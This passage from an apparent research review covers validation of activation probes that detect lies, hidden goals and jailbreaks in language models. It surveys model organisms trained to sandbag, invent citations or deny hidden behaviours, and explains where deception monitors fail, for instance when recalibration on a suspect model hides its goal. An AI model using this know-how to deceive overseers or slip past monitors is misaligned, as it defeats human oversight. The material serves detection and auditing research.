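Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces in the model organisms are a form of overfitting. An organism's training examples all share a theme, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. In two of three models, removing δ made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary text.

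A detector could use these traces to recognise the training instead of the behaviour. Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduces the traces, and one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data was enough to reduce them greatly. With equal parts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a realistic organism and one that clearly has the behaviour they want to detect.

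### Whether test models believe what they deny

*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (2026), examines the labels more closely. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is not lying if training made it believe this, or if it has only learned to produce those words.

A survey of seven families of existing model organisms found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of their false statements. The creators of one family wrote that their underperforming models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." Asking the models doesn't settle the question either, because an unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the usual base for these organisms, confessed to hidden behaviours it had never learned on 17.5% to 20% of questions about them. Two Qwen models did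 so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues also checked a public test set in which models under pressure give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. An AI checker disputed the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every dispute meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would agree with the labels in 66% of the first group and 87% of the second. That is a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, almost exactly the ceiling for depression. The checker may have been wrong, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much labelling errors affected earlier results.

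To get firmer labels, they trained 13 organisms from two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The organisms had seven hidden behaviours:

- assuming that the user is a woman
- assuming that the user is a man
- inventing citations about AI safety
- promoting itself over other models
- steering users away from harming animals
- flattering Anthropic researchers
- deliberately failing at mathematics in English

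For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it and collected the base model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. They used another model to lightly edit these outputs, then trained the base model on them without the prompt. The resulting organisms discuss the behaviour openly in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the models to write such reasoning, so it might not reflect what the models compute. They therefore also tested for the belief in tasks unlike the training data, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine form. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 78% of these tests when built on Qwen 3.6 and 60% when built on Qwen 3.5. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics organisms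 reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence than there was for earlier organisms, but the gender belief was not active every time it was relevant.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues collected about 5,000 honest and dishonest answers to trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure.

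They tested four detectors, three of which don't read the model's reasoning. The first was an instruction-pair probe, like those Natarajan and colleagues studied. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, used the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it had just lied. The third used the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions, rather than its activations. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read both the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the model had lied.

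On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The detectors that didn't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
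|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers fitted these detectors separately to each organism, so moving a probe between models can't explain the losses. Balanced accuracy fell more than AUROC, so part of its fall comes from thresholds that didn't suit the new answers.

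Trained lies differed from the trivia lies in origin and subject. To separate these factors, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender behaviours, so that it told the same kind of lie without being trained to. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so they failed on this kind of lie whether it was trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its lower score on the trained gender organisms probably comes from the training. This control covered only one kind of hidden behaviour.

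The organisms may also be easier to catch than a model that learned to lie in some other way. Their training began with prompted answers, so their lies may still resemble prompted lies. The researchers also didn't train them to evade the detectors.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

The GPT-5.5 Pro judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, but this was partly a result of how the cases were selected. Suppose an organism lies 100 times and its reasoning reveals the lie in 40 of them. A judge that catches only those 40 detects 40% of the lies. If the researchers first discard the 60 lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal, the same judge detects 100%. The judge's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a model whose reasoning doesn't mention its aims.

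The same problem affects any test of a lie detector. Researchers can count a missed lie as an error only if they know the model was lying, which requires another way to detect what it believes. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. These may also be easier for the detector to catch, so the test may overstate how well it would do on better-hidden lies.

Cooney and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that a model holds a belief, none sufficient alone. First, the model may express the belief or act on it in another setting, but it may not hold the belief when it gives the answer in question. Second, its activations may suggest the belief, but the tools for reading them are unreliable. Third, researchers may infer the belief from a prompt or from training, but the model may not have accepted it.

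Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by labelling a model organism's behaviour instead of its beliefs. For example, they can show that it invents citations without proving what it believes about them, then test whether a detector helps to find that behaviour. Cooney and colleagues think detectors could already contribute to audits in this way, but that confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it lacks a certain goal, are far out of reach.

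### A later test on the same organisms

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on the seven organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B. The table compares the AUROC of its probes with that of the Did-You-Lie probe. The Did-You-Lie figures for individual behaviours are approximate, and the ranges cover four layers.

| Hidden behaviour | Did-You-Lie probe | FIBS linear probes, one layer each | Largest FIBS probe |
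|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citations, self-promotion, animals, flattery | 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Assuming the user's gender | 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Failing at mathematics | 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The design of the probe explains part of the difference. The largest FIBS probe uses six layers and many tokens, and the best single-layer probe trained on the same data scored 0.09 lower. That leaves about 0.11 of the total gap of 0.19 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding), and the researchers didn't separate its possible causes. The training data are an obvious candidate, because the FIBS probes learned from many kinds of falsehood while the Did-You-Lie probe learned only from questions about which country a city is in. The test questions and the honest answers used for comparison also differed.

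The choice of organisms may matter too. Cooney and colleagues averaged results over both base models, while the FIBS researchers used only Qwen 3.6, whose gender organisms had shown their hidden belief more consistently. If some denials by the Qwen 3.5 organisms weren't really lies, those denials would have lowered even a perfect detector's score.

In this comparison, the FIBS probes also processed the model's reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. When the researchers removed the reasoning and appended a question about truthfulness, the largest probe's median AUROC was still about 0.9. But its average AUROC for the two gender organisms was 0.82, no better than the Did-You-Lie probe's.

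The probe caught a median of 40% of lies across these seven organisms and an eighth that the FIBS researchers had trained, with the reasoning removed and thresholds that flagged at most 2% of honest answers. Using the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying a lie caught a median of 39%.

The FIBS paper suggests that the mathematics organism, the hardest to catch, may not believe it has the hidden goal when it is only asked about it. In a test of this idea, the organism first gave a deliberately wrong answer to a mathematics question, and that answer stayed in the conversation. The probe's AUROC on its later denials was 0.93, compared with 0.63 without the earlier question and answer.

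The wrong answer may have made the model aware of its goal, as the researchers propose. But it also added evidence to the conversation that contradicted the denial, and the probe had learned mainly from such contradictions. AUROC rose for all eight organisms, including those whose denials the probe already detected well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the original denials were sincere or whether the probe missed real lies.

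## Alarm thresholds and rare events

Because harmful cases are rare, a detector can rank cases well and still raise alarms that are nearly all false. The share of alarms that are real is called the positive predictive value. It depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of harmful cases it catches), its false positive rate, and the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful).

### The share of alarms that are real

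Call the sensitivity t, the false positive rate f and the base rate p. Out of N cases, pN are harmful and the detector catches tpN of them. It also flags f(1 − p)N harmless cases. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives

predictive value = tp / [tp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, the detector catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

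| False positive rate | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of alarms that are real in the second row only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For about half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

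AUROC can stay the same while the number of alarms grows fivefold. Suppose that about 100 in every million conversations are harmful, and that harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A detector that catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones then has an AUROC of 0.995. If every score rises by 0.68 standard deviations, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags 5% of harmless conversations. Alarms rise from about 10,000 per million conversations to about 50,000. The detector also catches 97.5% of harmful conversations, which adds only seven or eight real alarms per million.

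A second check can make a low predictive value tolerable. OpenAI's system, for example, pauses a model's output while a second check examines the content. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 81 real and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% are real. This assumes the two checks' errors are independent. If the same harmless stories about weapons trigger both checks, many more false alarms will remain.

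### Predicting suicide and self-harm

Psychiatrists have the same problem when they try to predict suicide. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled results from 53 studies, most of which used health records. They calculated predictive values using yearly base rates of 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment.

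| Outcome and type of study | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 9% | 16% |

A cohort study follows a whole group of patients, while a case-control study picks people who harmed themselves (the cases) and compares them with people who did not. The case-control studies had a much higher AUROC but no better predictive value, because their algorithms also flagged more people who did not go on to harm themselves. If half the people in such a study are cases, about 90% of those flagged will be cases, but we can learn little about ordinary patients from that percentage.

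The predictive value also varies greatly between groups of people. Spittal and colleagues considered an algorithm that is ten times as likely to flag people who later have the outcome as people who don't. If it were used to predict suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is 1 in 10,000, 0.1% of its flags would be correct. The figure would be 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm (which has a rate of 2%) and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same patients (16%). They concluded that algorithms for predicting suicide and self-harm are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

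Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic. Across 29 external validations, they found a median C index (equivalent to AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.81, similar to prediction models in other areas of medicine. They argue that services with limited resources have to judge risk somehow, and that a model could make those judgements more consistent. They identified five models whose predicted risks roughly matched what happened to new patients. But only nine of the 29 validations checked whether predicted and actual risks matched, and even some of the five models overestimated the risk of suicide by a factor of two to four for the patients they ranked highest.

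The two reviews disagree partly about what a prediction should be used for. A 6% chance of suicide could justify phoning someone, but would be weak grounds for admitting them to hospital.

### High AUROC with few detections

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches anything at a low false positive rate. Suppose every attack gets the same score, and 92% of harmless prompts score lower and 8% higher. The AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts has to be above the attacks' score, so the detector misses every attack.

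In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that a detector with a high AUROC can miss almost every attack at a fixed alarm threshold. They tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, including one that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-3-8B, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts separated these attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.918. But at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught only 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama-2-7B, a small change in the threshold raised the share of these attacks it caught from 11.4% to 100%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

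The result also depends on what counts as one case. An agent may give a detector many chances to raise a false alarm during a single task, as a long prompt does. With ten independent chances and a false positive rate of 5% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. False alarms in one task probably occur together, which would lower the figure, though not below 5%.

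Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predicted whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just read in a tool result. Each task had ten planned attempts. Gao used separate tasks to set alarm thresholds that would limit the share of tasks in which any safe attempt raised a false alarm. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. At the threshold for a 10% limit, another probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of tasks, and a version that also used the text did so in 20%.

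Counting ten attempts as one case is strict, and a system that runs each task once would need its own threshold. Gao also found that activations can help at low false positive rates. Adding them to a text classifier raised detection of high-stakes prompts from 38% to 64% at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts.

### An error in a published threshold

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They scored each answer by averaging the probe's scores across its tokens, and reported catching 96% of deceptive role-play answers with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

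Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. It should have averaged the scores within each answer and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those averages. With this corrected, detection on the role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

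Pooling tokens gives long answers more weight than short ones. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two short answers have ten tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 20 of the 9,820 tokens score above 0, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0. A threshold just above 0 would flag both short answers, or 2% of answers instead of the intended 1%. Something similar may explain the drop in detection, although single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would have the opposite effect.

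The correction does not affect the AUROCs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change how much the probe caught. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have replied publicly to the correction.

### Thresholds on new traffic

A correctly calculated threshold can still fail on different prompts. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, but only 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. The overall false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary prompts and 35% of benign but harmful-sounding ones. If the harmful-sounding prompts grow from 1% to 12% of benign traffic, the false positive rate rises from 1.3% to 5.1% without any change to the model or the probe.

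The detection rate can change just as much. Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark, and those prompts tended to get lower scores.

Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset. At that threshold, probes moved from another model flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words, and probes trained on the model itself flagged 27%. Moving the probes therefore explains little of the increase from 5%.

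Real users' prompts cause the same problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those thresholds, linear probes flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts in two collections of real conversations.

*SpecGuard*, a detector of hidden triggers, has a similar weakness. It monitors an acceptance rate that drops when a trigger is present. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports that the average rate without a trigger ranges from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for mathematics problems. A threshold that suits mathematics could therefore flag many ordinary summaries, even though triggers lower the rate in both.

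### Recalibration and what it cannot show

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the threshold, as Shire and Kim did after model updates, using a sample of harmless traffic from where the detector will run. This works as long as later traffic resembles the sample.

Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated their linear probes on real users' prompts. The table gives the average share of attacks caught across the twelve families. The second column shows the false positive rate on real users' prompts before recalibration.

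| Model | False positive rate with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught with the Dolly threshold | Attacks caught after recalibration to 5% | Attacks caught after recalibration to 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The old thresholds had caught so many attacks partly because they flagged so many prompts of every kind. Even at the 1% target, most alarms would be false if only 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack.

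A lower target for the false positive rate also requires far more data. Gao calculates that a developer who sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of independent harmless cases needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no more than 5%. Showing with the same confidence that a miss rate is no more than 5% likewise takes 59 models without a miss. For a false positive limit of 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000 harmless cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit.

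At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 conversations would include about three harmful ones. If the detector works, these will have some of the highest scores, and a threshold set above those scores would miss similar conversations. Someone therefore has to review the highest-scoring conversations before the developer sets the threshold.

Even perfect recalibration on harmless traffic can't show how many harmful cases a detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random could be recalibrated to flag 5% of harmless prompts, and it would catch only 5% of harmful ones. Alpman and Altun recalibrated several detectors on half of XSTest's safe prompts, and all of them flagged about 5% of the other half. On the prompts labelled unsafe, the share they caught ranged from 6% for one version of relative representations to 86% for difference-of-means probes trained on the model itself.

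Such labels are hard to get from real traffic. To find 100 harmful conversations at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about a million at random. Reviewing only the alarms would take much less work, but they would learn nothing about the conversations the detector failed to flag.

Recalibration can even hide the disposition a detector is meant to find. Suppose a hidden goal raises the scores of all a model's conversations equally. Recalibrating on that model's own traffic would raise the threshold by the same amount, so the detector would flag 1% of conversations whether or not the model had the goal.

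## How to validate a detector for new models and deployments

Some parts of validation are much easier for AI detectors than for psychiatric biomarkers. Researchers can run the same text through the same model as often as necessary, whereas a psychiatrist can't scan a brain twice in exactly the same state. They can also alter a model to test whether a pattern in its activations causes a behaviour, and they can deliberately train a behaviour into it. The hardest part is finding enough independent models to test on.

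### Repeatable measurements and few subjects

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often a probe changes its verdict when the same model runs the same input again. The probes classified film reviews and text messages on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri changed only the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together) and the numerical precision. When the probes read the model at the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

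A model's runs become less repeatable once it starts generating text. Rounding differences can change which token the model picks, which changes the text that every later token is based on. In a common 16-bit format, 25% of paired runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth token. Detector verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens had diverged, but in at most 0.15% where they matched. Researchers testing a detector's repeatability should therefore save the model's output and feed it back in instead of generating it again.

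Developers also keep earlier versions of their models, so they can compare a model with its own past state at any saved stage of training. *Why brain disease biomarkers need an approach shift* argues that making this comparison in patients is essential to progress, but that most public collections of patient data don't allow it.

Independent models on which to test a detector are scarce. A hospital can recruit another hundred unrelated patients, but most language models descend from a few dozen base models. Next year's patients will resemble this year's, but new models may have a different design, like the mixture-of-experts model on which Bakker and Louizos's mathematics probes failed. Training may also change the signal that a detector measures.

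### What medicine asks of a biomarker

The US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health define the main terms in a glossary called BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools). A biomarker needs a context of use, a statement of what the test is for and how people will use it. Analytical validation then shows that the test measures accurately and repeatably under a set procedure. Clinical validation shows that the measurement identifies or predicts the condition of interest.

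Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues (2020) ran one of the better tests of this kind in *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites*. They built a classifier from 71,631 brain connections in 713 people at four Japanese sites, then applied it to 521 people at five other sites. Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) did the same for autism in *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, starting with data from 730 Japanese adults.

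| Marker and people tested | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Depression, original sites (149 patients, 564 controls) | 66% | 0.74 |
| Depression, new sites (236 patients, 285 controls) | 66% | 0.74 |
| Autism, original data (180 with autism, 550 controls) | 76% | 0.84 |
| Autism, new Japanese adults | 78% | 0.81 |
| Autism, US and Belgian adults | 62% | 0.70 |
| Autism, adolescents | 66% | 0.71 |
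| Autism, children | 61% | 0.66 |

The depression marker lost no accuracy at the new sites. The autism marker held up in Japan but lost 14 points abroad. The 70% that news coverage reported for the depression marker comes from the paper's abstract.

Both markers passed an external validation that most earlier ones would probably have failed, but neither is accurate enough for diagnosis. The depression marker also labelled 76% of patients with schizophrenia as depressed. Its context of use is therefore limited to separating depressed patients from healthy volunteers. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced clinician can do this fairly easily, and hope instead to use the marker to study depression and guide treatment.

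They also checked repeatability on scans of the nine healthy men from the earlier travelling-subject study. On average, the marker classified each man as healthy in 84.5% of his scans. In a simulation, its output varied only 25% to 40% as much as clinicians' judgements do. These results are good evidence of analytical validity but little evidence of clinical validity, because a marker can give the same wrong answer every time.

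In both studies, the researchers also corrected for differences between scanners at the new sites. Without this correction, accuracy on the new Japanese adults fell from 78% to 67%. The researchers therefore validated a marker together with a correction procedure, and a clinic would need both. Similarly, a probe that relies on a rotation or anchor texts to work on a new model must be validated together with that method.

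Medicine also has reporting rules, such as TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. Researchers who follow it report where their data came from, how they decided on the sample size and how performance varied between groups such as hospitals. It doesn't set a minimum standard for study design or model performance, and a poorly designed study can comply with every item.

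Adapted to activation detectors, these requirements lead to a protocol of nine steps.

### Steps 1 and 2: State the claim and count the models

A claim such as "this probe detects deception" is too vague to test. The developer should name the property, the models, the kind of traffic, the acceptable error rates and what will happen after an alarm. Otherwise a detector validated on one target can end up being used for another without anyone noticing.

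*Telling FIBS* has a good example of a precise target. Its probes detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. Researchers may conclude that a model believes something on any of three grounds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it.
- The model reliably says it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone.
- The model could not have done well in training without accepting it.

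The definition leaves out misleading statements that are true, so a developer who cares about those needs another detector.

The next step is to count independent models before counting prompts, because running thousands of prompts on a handful of models can give false precision. Alpman and Altun tested 30 model pairs drawn from only six models, so they calculated uncertainty by resampling the source and target models as well as the pairs. Their main conclusions still held, but several small differences on single tasks did not. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) addresses the same problem with a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own baseline to account for the similarity of results from the same model.

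### Step 3: Hold out families, developers and methods

The test models should come from families and developers whose models were not used to build the detector. Some models belong to two groups. DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen and Llama, for example, should count as DeepSeek models and also as Qwen or Llama models.

The test should also use new ways of producing the behaviour, because a detector may have learned to recognise the method. *Rift* changed both the model family and the method. It trained probes on role-play lies in one family, then tested them in another on a game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The probes still detected the lies, although the evidence was mixed after controlling for length.

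*Telling FIBS* reports two more tests of this kind. In one, the researchers kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it towards another answer. The other used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Nobody had trained these models to lie for an experiment. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the political questions, except on the smallest model. But the researchers used only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier.

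Holding out single examples is often not enough. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) studies whether a model's activations show that it is about to give in when a user pushes back. Different attempts at one question share the same opening, so the researchers held out all attempts at a question together. Natarajan and colleagues were less strict. They chose the single best deception probe using 50 examples from each of three datasets that also appeared in the final evaluation. They did not reuse those examples, but the evaluation on those three datasets was no longer a test on unseen datasets.

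### Step 4: Run the same inputs on every model

When every model processes the same inputs, researchers can separate a detector's possible failures. The average score for model m on task t with label y is

score = μ + M(m) + T(t) + L(y) + ML(m, y) + TL(t, y)

Here μ is the overall average, and M, T and L are the effects of the model, the task and the label. ML is how much the gap between positive and negative cases in a particular model differs from the average gap, and TL is how much the gap on a particular task differs from it.

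A probe can be tested on new models by running the same honest and deceptive answers through each one, much as travelling-subject studies scan the same people at every site. Suppose the probe's scores average 0 for honest answers and 4 for deceptive ones in the model it was built on, 3 and 7 in a second model, and 3 and 4 in a third, with the same spread in all three. In the second model, both averages are 3 points higher, so raising the threshold by 3 fixes the problem. In the third, the gap between the averages has shrunk from 4 points to 1, and no threshold can separate the answers as well as before.

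The data for validating a hidden-goal detector should include at least two versions of each base model, one with the goal and one that had the same kind of training without it. Otherwise the detector could predict the label from the model family or the training procedure.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows why a crossed design matters. For each of 30 personas, the researchers fine-tuned a model and trained a new truth probe on it. They then scored 14,400 statements using all four combinations of model (old or new) and probe (old or new). Changing the model lowered the average score by 0.32, and changing the probe lowered it by 0.40, even though the old and new probes pointed in almost the same direction (cosine about 0.97). A researcher who compared only the old model and probe with the new model and probe would have wrongly attributed both drops to fine-tuning.

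The test models also have to be realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model organism should reliably show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have outputs and activations that look natural on ordinary prompts. Its survey includes four earlier projects that measured the behaviour, but only one of them checked whether the activations looked natural, and only partly. Without that check, a detector may pass by recognising traces of narrow training.

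### Step 5: Compare with text and with meaningless directions

A probe is worth having only if it adds something to what the text already shows. The simplest comparison is a classifier that uses the same text but not the activations. Alpman and Altun found that two such classifiers had an AUROC of 0.76 on a benchmark of harmful requests, compared with 0.95 for probes transferred from another model. But on long documents with hidden instructions, the transferred probes reached only 0.72 to 0.76, while a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.84.

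Researchers can also test a detector on true and false statements that can't be told apart by their text. *Telling FIBS* did this by comparing true and false denials of the same hidden goal. Probes caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. However, the study trained a separate probe for each of its two models, so it did not test a fixed detector on a new model.

Another comparison is to give a text monitor the probe's scores and see whether the monitor improves. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier research in which the improvement was weak, and in which the scores made the monitor worse on a dataset where the text alone was enough to determine what was true. It also describes AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that used only the models' outputs did better on AuditBench than tools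 that read activations, and some tools that worked when tested on their own failed when an investigator agent used them.

Random directions are a weaker control than directions trained on shuffled labels. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that random directions scored close to 0.5 in all six models tested, well below its trained probes. But random directions don't depend on the prompts, while any trained direction reflects their format and source. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) keeps the prompts and the method but shuffles the labels. Directions trained this way reached 70% to 116% of the published scores they were compared with, and only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept scored more than two standard deviations above the control. A simple word-count classifier also predicted the test labels with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high score on such a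 test is weak evidence of what the model represents.

### Steps 6 and 7: Fix the detector, then have someone else test it once

Before the test, the developer should fix the probe's weights, the layer and tokens it reads, the method for moving it between models, and the rule for setting its threshold, so that they can't pick whichever version happens to do best. If the probe detects harmful requests, the developer can reset its threshold on harmless traffic from each new model. If it detects a hidden goal, the threshold has to come from other models, because recalibrating on the suspect model could make the detector miss the goal.

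*Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for signs of a model's future choices in its activations, took this step unusually seriously. The study froze the protocol and 16 predictors, ran the model on 4,800 test cases and stored the activations separately from the answers. It then opened the answers once and changed nothing afterwards. During development, its main probe had scored 0.030 on a measure where chance was 0.028, while a comparison model that used the text and the choice scored 0.156.

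The plan should also include a pass mark. The capitulation study required an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a result more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. It also used the same method to detect whether the user had pushed back at all, which is easy to detect. This positive control helps show whether a failure comes from a missing signal or a broken method.

Someone other than the developer should then run the test once, on models the developer has never seen. When a test set is used repeatedly, developers end up fitting their detectors to it, even unintentionally. Itahashi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 93% of studies that classified autism from brain data had used the ABIDE dataset, so a new classifier's success on ABIDE is weak evidence that it will work on other data.

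Several AI studies have done part of this. Bakker and Louizos fixed their probes and their choice of source model before introducing the outside model families, but they ran the test themselves. Cooney and colleagues re-ran another team's published probe and found the error in its threshold. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a blind auditing game, in which teams looked for a hidden objective that others had trained into a model. Having an outside team test a frozen activation detector on unseen models would combine the strengths of all three studies.

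Developers who don't want to give outsiders access to a model's activations could run the frozen detector themselves and send the scores to a tester who alone knows the labels. The organisers of the ADHD-200 competition similarly withheld the diagnoses.

### Step 8: Report each stratum

An average can hide a complete failure in one group, so the report should give results for each model family, task, method of inducing the behaviour and important deployment setting. One model organism in *Telling FIBS* steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its lies when it denied this goal to enterprise customers, with a false positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may not believe it has the goal. Whether or not that explanation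 is right, an auditor who tested only that persona would have missed the goal.

Individual verdicts within a group can also change while the group's accuracy stays nearly the same. Khatri found that differences in accuracy between two runs understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. After an update, a developer should therefore compare the old and new verdicts case by case.

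### Step 9: Revalidate after set kinds of change

The developer should decide in advance which changes require which checks. The evidence on updates supports rules along these lines:

| Change | Main risk | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size or number format | Invalid activations, or different output text | Rerun stored texts and compare each verdict |
| Compressed weights | Usually a small loss of ranking | Rerun labelled cases and reset the threshold |
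| Fine-tuning | A shifted threshold, a worse ranking or both | Rerun labelled cases, realign or retrain, then reset the threshold |
| New users, tools or prompt lengths | More false alarms or missed cases | Collect new harmless traffic and labelled cases of the new kind |
| New base model | Any of these failures | Repeat the whole protocol |
| Training meant to remove the disposition | A lost signal while the disposition remains | Put a model with a known goal through the same training |

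Even the first row can matter. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in a 16-bit format with a limited range, the activations exceeded that range, and most of the stored values were not valid numbers. Duan's predictions of staleness could help a developer with many probes decide which to test first.

The check in the last row starts with a copy of the old model that has a known hidden goal. The developer applies the new training to this copy, then checks whether its behaviour still shows the goal. If it does but the detector's score has fallen, the training has weakened the detector's signal without removing the goal.

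### A worked example

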